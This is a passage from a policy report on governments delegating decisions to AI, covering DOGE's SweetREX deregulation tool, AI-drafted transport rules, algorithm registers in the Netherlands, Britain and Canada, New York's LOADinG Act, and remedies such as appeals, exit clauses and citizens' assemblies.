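The closest documented match to Rozenshtein's presidential model is SweetREX, a tool that DOGE presented to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in the summer of 2025. An executive order had directed agencies to find regulations to repeal. DOGE turned the order into more than 8,000 words of instructions for a language model, which examined HUD's regulations section by section and recommended what to delete.

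Some of its nine criteria were legal, such as whether a statute clearly authorised the regulation. Others were political, such as whether the costs to private parties appeared to outweigh the benefits to the public. HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), the set of guides and slides for the department's staff, made elimination "the default case". Reviewers who wanted to keep a section that the model had marked for deletion were to write three or four sentences explaining why. They needed about one sentence to delete a section that it had marked to keep, and only had to select "agree" to accept a deletion. According to the slides, agency staff would make all the decisions. But the rules made it easier to agree with the model than to overrule it, and the model applied the White House's priorities.

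It isn't clear how much effect this had. A DOGE presentation claimed that its deregulation tool had reviewed more than 1,000 sections at HUD and driven "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, according to The Independent's summary of a Washington Post report. But FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* quotes a source who could not tell from the documents whether HUD had written or repealed any rule because of SweetREX. HUD didn't answer FedScoop's questions and omits the tool from its public list of AI uses. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* notes that the Treasury Department, by contrast, has disclosed a tool that can find regulations to rescind and draft the paperwork.

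The Transportation Department went furthest in using AI to draft regulations. In December 2025 a presenter told more than 100 employees that Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing them, ProPublica reported. The next month the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. The department writes safety rules for aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. It had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule, according to one employee. Two of the administration's technology officials doubted Zerzan's claim that the department was leading a wider federal effort, and one called it marketing.

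Agencies more often use AI to handle public comments on proposed rules. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative model to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a rule, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. Totals of supporters and opponents could mislead officials who rely on them. The Environmental Protection Agency tells the public that commenting "is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment often helps more than a thousand form letters.

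The EPA also tells commenters that AI may sort and summarise their comments, but that people draft the agency's responses. According to National Law Review, the agency's list of AI uses includes a pilot in one region where AI also drafts responses. The two statements might be compatible if staff rewrite the drafts, but a commenter who read only the first would not expect AI to write a draft.

### Can the public find out, and does it matter who writes the reasons?

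A 2022 law requires federal agencies to publish lists of their AI uses, but the lists don't show which regulations an agency used a tool on. The administrative law scholar Bridget Dooling argues that people can't contest the use of AI in a rule without knowing that the agency used it (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Under the presumption of regularity, courts assume that officials have done their jobs properly unless someone shows otherwise. Dooling argues that this presumption was easier to justify when courts could assume that agencies controlled the writing of their own rules.

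Outsiders have had to press for details. Democracy Forward, the legal group that obtained the SweetREX documents, had sued HUD and three other agencies in October 2025 over unanswered requests for records, according to Mintz's *Democracy Forward Files Complaint for AI Transparency in Federal Government* (2025). Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, describes the cheaper method of asking in a public comment. His organisation did this for the proposed rule on "Schedule Policy/Career", a plan to make career officials in policy jobs easier to dismiss. It asked the government's personnel office whether it had used AI on the rule, what prompts it had entered and how staff had checked the output. Ascher argues that an agency must at least give a reasoned reply to such a request.

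The duty to give reasons is meant to make officials think, as well as to give the public something to challenge. The public can challenge the reasons whoever wrote them, because a court can judge what is on the page, and junior staff and contractors already write much of what agencies publish. But officials may learn less if they don't explain the decision themselves. An essay on Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, compares officials to a teacher who discovers a gap in her own understanding while explaining a subject to a class. Someone at the Transportation Department demonstration recalled the presenter calling most of the explanatory text that accompanies a rule "word salad". An official who believes that will learn little from reading text that Gemini wrote.

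Officials should also be open to changing their minds when they read the public's comments. Courts can disqualify a decision-maker whose mind is "unalterably closed", though Ascher and Lewis know of no case in which a challenger has met that standard. They suggest that a challenger could succeed when an agency uses AI, because the agency can instruct a model never to question its premises. SweetREX was less closed than that, since its reviewers could overrule it, but its instructions specified in advance which answer to defend.

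Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, expects AI to give agencies better-looking justifications without improving their decisions, unless reforms hold agencies accountable for results. Caputo, whose more hopeful view Broughel criticises, accepts that agencies need the right incentives. If Broughel is right, judges who rely on the quality of an agency's written reasons will find it harder to spot a decision that nobody thought through.

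### Could AI strengthen legislatures?

Legislators can use AI to write laws as well as to oversee the people who carry them out. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it told his colleagues only after the vote that ChatGPT had written it. By the end of 2024, a fifth of staff in American state legislatures reported using AI, and another two-fifths were considering it, according to an essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders.

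Schneier and Sanders argue that the effect on power depends on whose wishes the AI is used to carry out. If party leaders or lobbyists supply a tool that turns their policies into finished bills, members who rely on it hand over their own power. A member who controls her own tool could turn her principles into legal text without a lobbyist's help, and could take in far more letters from constituents than her staff can read. Schneier and Sanders would prefer that to drafting by a lobbyist, which is a sensible comparison because many members have never written their own bills.

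Central control is cheaper, though, because a party leader can pay for one good system and offer it to every member, while each member who wants independence has to find, test and maintain her own. A legislature could provide a shared tool that no party controls, but someone would still choose its default settings. In France, the government built a model to help parliament deal with amendments. That may save time, but it also makes parliament depend on software from the executive it is meant to check.

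Oversight has a similar imbalance. O'Keefe and his colleagues note that the executive branch has more tasks for AI than Congress does and can act as a unified body, while members of Congress usually follow their parties. They ask whether engineers could design the executive branch's AI systems to send committees automatic updates, comply with subpoenas or report lawbreaking to Congress. These are research questions, and a president could veto a law that required any of these functions.

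Congress could use AI for some oversight without the president's agreement. A committee with ten staff could use a model to search 50,000 pages of agency records for contradictions and compare what officials said in testimony with what they wrote at the time. But the committee would still need the records, and if an agency refused to hand them over, it would have to issue a subpoena and might spend years in court trying to enforce it.

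## What would keep delegated decisions under public control?

A legislature can demand access to an agency's records before the agency switches a system on, so that a committee does not have to sue for them later. Most proposed remedies try to settle such matters early. Some give the public the power to authorise a system, others to know about it, contest its decisions or withdraw from it. Many include human review, which helps mainly when the reviewer has information beyond the machine's output.

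### Reserving decisions for people

A legislature can reserve certain decisions for people, or forbid agencies from using a system until elected representatives approve it. San Francisco did both in 2019. It barred city departments from using facial recognition and made them seek approval from the elected Board of Supervisors for other surveillance technology. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that the city's police had since asked other forces to run facial recognition searches for them. That year voters passed a ballot measure letting the police try some new technology for a year before seeking approval. Supporters of the original rules disliked the change, but the public had authorised it.

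New York State's LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government) was more ambitious. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024 required meaningful human review when state agencies used automated systems for certain functions, along with assessments of the systems' effects. Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act amended* reports that an amendment removed both requirements the following February, before they took effect. In December 2025 Hochul signed an expansion that partly restored them and extended them to local government, but another amendment repealed them again two months later. According to the Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act*, the governor and legislative leaders negotiated such amendments in private, and neither requirement ever bound an agency.

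The job protections survived. The bill that Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced that January (New York State Senate, 2026) is now law until July 2028. It forbids most public employers to transfer "existing duties and functions currently performed by employees" to an AI system. This keeps decisions with people, almost as a side effect of protecting jobs. If a county official decides food-aid claims today, the county may not hand that duty to an AI system, even if she keeps her job and her pay. The teachers' union NYSUT (2025) supported the expansion partly to stop AI from becoming the sole decision-maker for vital public services.

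The clause leaves large gaps in protection for the public. Unions are able to enforce it and have reason to, but a family whose claim was refused would probably need some other law. The definition of an AI system also excludes basic automation and systems that follow pre-recorded rules. That would probably exclude Robodebt and MiDAS, the two systems in this field with the best-documented harm.

The Manhattan Institute, which opposes the law, objects that the law forbids the transfers of routine work that make AI useful. It cites an estimate that saving one minute on each of the British central government's 143 million complex but repetitive transactions a year would free 1,200 person-years of work. The institute found no formal dispute under the law, so there is little evidence yet that the clause has blocked a useful system or protected a claimant.

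In Section 889 of the 2019 defence act, Congress restricted federal purchases of telecommunications and video-surveillance equipment from five named Chinese companies, including Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. Since August 2020, the section has also restricted federal contracts with firms that use such equipment themselves. Huawei sued and lost in a federal trial court. TechCrunch reported in 2021 that several agencies had bought cameras from a subsidiary of Dahua, another of the five companies, despite the restrictions.

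Section 889 is a better precedent for democratic control than Hegseth's designation of Anthropic, because lawmakers chose which companies to name and voted on them publicly. But it only restricts suppliers, and most of the harm described in this report came from how agencies used a product. An agency could comply with Section 889 and still buy a system like MiDAS from an American firm.

### What registers show and what they miss

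Authorising a system does little for public control if nobody knows the agency runs it. The Dutch government opened a public register of algorithms in December 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal. Each entry describes a system and what an organisation uses it for. On 5 June 2026 the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions, up from 675 at the start of 2025. Amsterdam and Maastricht had both joined, but Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions and Maastricht had published none.

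Readers can't tell from the total how many systems are missing. Members of the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer, cited a 2024 finding by the national audit office that only 5% of high-risk systems were in the register. Open State (2024), which campaigns for open government, put the share of all impactful algorithms at 2%. Some ministries then improved, and by May 2025 the justice and asylum ministries had registered just over 40% of theirs, according to a document in the government's official publications, Officiële Bekendmakingen.

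The tax authority had identified 84 impactful algorithms and published 35 register entries by June 2025, according to a letter to the lower house, the Tweede Kamer. Some entries covered several algorithms. The office that now handles childcare benefit planned to register its own algorithms only in 2026, although the agency's history was a major reason for creating the register.

The Dutch Ministry of the Interior (2025) decided not to make registration a legal duty for the time being. It preferred to develop standards that auditors could check, and asked the government's own auditors to test the register's quality and completeness.

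Britain's experience suggests that making transparency mandatory helps. The government launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021 but published only six records before the standard became mandatory for central departments. It published 53 more over the next 12 months, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). By spring 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site.

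The British rule is also only a policy, but the government has tied it to funding. In UK Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the minister Ian Murray says that a team requesting a budget for a tool within the standard's scope must commit to publishing a record before it receives the money. This is a good way to enforce a rule without a court, though it may miss a tool that arrives as a free update to software the department already uses. Murray also said that no single mandated mechanism counts every AI tool in use, so it is hard to tell what share the 125 records cover. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows exemptions, for instance where disclosure would harm law enforcement, hurt someone's commercial interests or help people game a process, which is much the same reason SyRI's operators gave for secrecy.

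Elsewhere, mandatory disclosure has worked less well. New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) reports that 13 of roughly 100 state agencies listed a total of 19 programs in the state's first AI inventory. The motor vehicles department listed tools for checking documents and translating forms but left out the facial recognition it had used since 2010. California reported no high-risk uses. In Australia, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) describes many agencies' compulsory statements as hard to find or uninformative. In these schemes, each agency decides whether its own tools count, and it rarely faces consequences for failing to disclose them.

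Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to new federal systems since 2020, bases a department's duties on what it discloses about a system. Before launching a system that makes or supports decisions about people, the department must complete a questionnaire and publish the result. The score assigns the system to one of four levels, based on how serious and how reversible its effects are. At the top two levels a person must make the final decision, and at the highest the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve the system. The directive also requires notice, an explanation and a way to challenge the decision.

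This is the most complete of the schemes on paper, but the federal government has published few assessments. By 2024 it had published fewer than 20, while a team led by Joanna Redden at Western University had found 303 automated tools that Canadian public bodies had used or tried. The gap overstates the failure, because the directive didn't cover many of those tools. Departments also answer the questionnaire about their own systems, and a lower score means less work for them.

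Making registers compulsory or a condition of funding produces more entries, but it isn't clear that the entries have helped anyone overturn a bad decision. *Working in the open*, from Britain's Government Digital Service, mentions a March 2026 evaluation of whether the records increase public understanding and trust, but doesn't give the findings.

### From one appeal to a pattern

A register helps a refused claimant only if she knows which entry to look up. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), a letter to parliament, reports that the agencies researchers questioned didn't mention in their decisions that automated risk selection played a part, though some were preparing to. The study also found that agencies didn't yet test routinely for discrimination and might not recognise all their own tools as risk selection. It was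 small, and the ministry warns against generalising from it.

Notice would be the easiest remedy, since it takes only a sentence in a letter. Giving reasons and hearing appeals take more work, and much depends on who goes without the money while a case is pending. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops a person's welfare payments. The state therefore bears the cost of a possible mistake until the hearing. Michigan instead took tax refunds from people who had never seen the accusation against them. The objection to holding the hearing first is that some people who aren't entitled to the money will keep it for longer, and an agency may never get it back. That risk seems acceptable where the payment covers food or rent, but less clearly so for a business grant.

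A claimant shouldn't have to work out whether the agency or its vendor made the mistake. In *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, Sill (2026) argues that agencies should be accountable for their vendors' AI as well as their own. Sill writes for the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, so support for this remedy extends beyond people who want a larger state.

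Individual appeals have the best record of any remedy in this group, but they didn't stop Robodebt. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose that people affected by a system report their experiences to an administrator, who pools the reports so that patterns in them can trigger action. Their model is the American vaccine-reporting system, which collects reports of possible side effects and is used to identify any that appear more often than expected, such as heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination.

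Suppose a system refuses 5,000 claims, 500 of them from people with irregular wages (the figures are invented). Sixty people report a wrongful refusal, and 30 of those have irregular wages. So 6% of the refused people with irregular wages reported a wrongful refusal, compared with about 0.7% of the other people refused, a difference nobody could see by reading one complaint.

The pattern would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove that the system was biased. People with irregular wages might complain more readily because a charity had helped them, and an organised campaign could flood the scheme with reports. People who never learn that software was involved won't report it. An independent body would need to receive the reports and have the power to make an agency respond, because Robodebt's department already had the appeal tribunal's rulings and could have pooled them itself. The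 method has long been used in medicine and aviation but is largely untested on government decisions. Dai and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no public scheme of this kind is in mainstream use for AI.

### Keeping a way out

In 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year contract worth about $1.3 billion with IBM to modernise and automate much of its welfare system. Complaints about lost documents and wrongful refusals followed, and in 2009 Governor Mitch Daniels cancelled the deal. The state moved to a hybrid system with more face-to-face contact. Indiana and IBM then fought in court for most of the next decade, until the state's supreme court upheld an award that left IBM owing $78 million. So a government can withdraw from a very large contract, but it may have to sustain years of litigation.

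An agency can leave a vendor more easily if its contract guarantees the right to test the system, access to its own data in a form that other software can read, and the vendor's help in moving to a replacement. The White House budget office issued two memoranda in April 2025 that move federal agencies in this direction. M-25-22, on buying AI, directs them to seek terms that allow continuing tests and keep them from being locked in to one vendor. It also restricts vendors' use of non-public government data for training. M-25-21, on using AI, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" systems, including testing, monitoring and a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using any high-impact system that fell short, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver.

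These terms are good, but the president's staff wrote them and can rewrite them. Neither memorandum covers national security systems, and the great majority of federal AI contracting by value is military. The buying rules apply to tenders from October 2025, so few agencies can have tried to leave a contract made under them.

Few provisions in state AI contracts address transparency, fairness or accountability, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026). Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari analysed contracts in California, Florida and Utah and classified 77% of the provisions as boilerplate, while 5.3% addressed transparency and 2.4% fairness and accountability. Some of the contracts last a decade or more, and states often adopt terms another state negotiated, so a weak clause can last for years and spread.

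The percentages are suggestive, but they are shares of clauses, and an agency may need only one well-drafted audit clause among a hundred others. A better measure would be the share of contracts with no such clause. Kim and Kesari recommend standard clauses, closer review of riskier purchases and a fact sheet from every vendor. They point out that a state can do this without passing an AI law.

An exit clause is useful only if the agency has another way to decide claims. Suppose an agency automates 100,000 claims a year, and one official can decide 1,000 (these figures are also invented). If the agency keeps five officials to decide a random 5% of claims by hand, it retains people who understand the work, and it can compare their decisions with the system's. But if the system failed, those five would need 20 years to decide one year's claims. A fallback plan therefore also has to cover the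 claims that staff can't reach, for example by continuing existing payments until an official can review them.

New York's ban on transferring duties keeps people doing far more than 5% of the work. That is probably the best public-interest argument for the ban, though it is an expensive way to keep a fallback. The evidence that in-house capacity makes it easier to withdraw a system comes from a few cases, such as Amsterdam, which dropped Smart Check while its caseworkers were still doing the job. Nobody has compared similar agencies with and without a fallback.

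### Should citizens set the goals, or the state own the model?

Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability* (2024), objects that most remedies leave the important choices to experts, including whether to use AI at all in a field such as child protection. His proposals include an authority independent of the executive to supervise the government's use of AI, and citizens' assemblies to help decide where and how society uses AI.

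In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen people hear evidence, question witnesses and make recommendations. Without needing to read code, they could decide how many honest claimants a fraud detection system may flag for each additional fraudulent one it catches. Engineers have no special qualification to make that decision, and legislators seldom want to make it.

Citizens' assemblies have worked on other subjects. Ireland's assembly recommended liberalising the abortion law in 2017, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. Holding a public vote also answers much of Lafont's worry about small panels. France's climate convention was less successful, because the government and parliament dropped or weakened many of its proposals even though President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter".

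Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts that an assembly needs competing experts, because a single set of advisers could capture it. A government could also ask a question so narrow that the answer didn't matter, as happened with Britain's AI juries in 2019. No one has yet tested an assembly that sets the goals of a working benefits system and returns every few years to revise them.

Public ownership goes further because it removes the vendor. If a state trains its own model or runs one that anyone can download, it can inspect the model, and no supplier can switch it off during a dispute. Switzerland's public universities and national supercomputing centre released such a model, Apertus, in 2025, along with its training data and methods. Public institutions can therefore build an open language model, but Apertus doesn't show that they can keep up with the strongest commercial ones.

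The main objection to public ownership is that it gives control to the government, which may not pass it on to the public. An Australian government department designed Robodebt, for example. A president could also adjust a government-owned model, and no company could refuse. Public ownership would help most with dependence on suppliers, but a publicly owned system would need the same registers, appeals and outside audits as a purchased one. An agency might only need to run an open model on its own computers, which costs far less than training one and still prevents a supplier from suddenly withdrawing it.

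### Can legislation keep pace?

These remedies take years to set up, but a vendor can replace its model in months. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, argues that the United States can no longer rely on its usual method, in which Congress passes a vague law and an expert agency fills in the details. The process was already slow and open to capture by industry. The Supreme Court has now let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies and told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law.

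Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, wants Congress to write the main duties into statute and give technical experts a deadline to set the standards. A plan by Senator Mark Kelly would allow six months. If the responsible agency missed its deadline, default rules in the statute would take effect automatically. Citizens and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the law.

She is writing about the companies that develop AI, and most of her examples concern catastrophic risks, but the default rule would suit delegated decisions well. A statute could provide that if an agency hasn't published a benefits system's error rates by a certain date, the system stops and the agency's staff take over. Delay would then hurt the agency that wanted the system, whereas now it mostly hurts claimants. The right to sue is harder to adapt, because federal courts generally require plaintiffs to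 have suffered an injury themselves.

Kornbluh models the default rule on one already used in environmental law. In 1984 Congress set dates after which firms could no longer bury untreated hazardous waste unless the Environmental Protection Agency had issued treatment standards. This gave industry a reason to want the standards on time, and the agency issued the last major set on the deadline in May 1990. By contrast, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties because the technical standards had fallen behind schedule.

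A strict default also gives its opponents a deadline for persuading the legislature to repeal it. In 14 months, New York's lawmakers twice enacted safeguards for automated decisions and twice repealed them, through negotiations that left little public record. A faster procedure would also have to be open, or voters still couldn't tell who had removed a safeguard.
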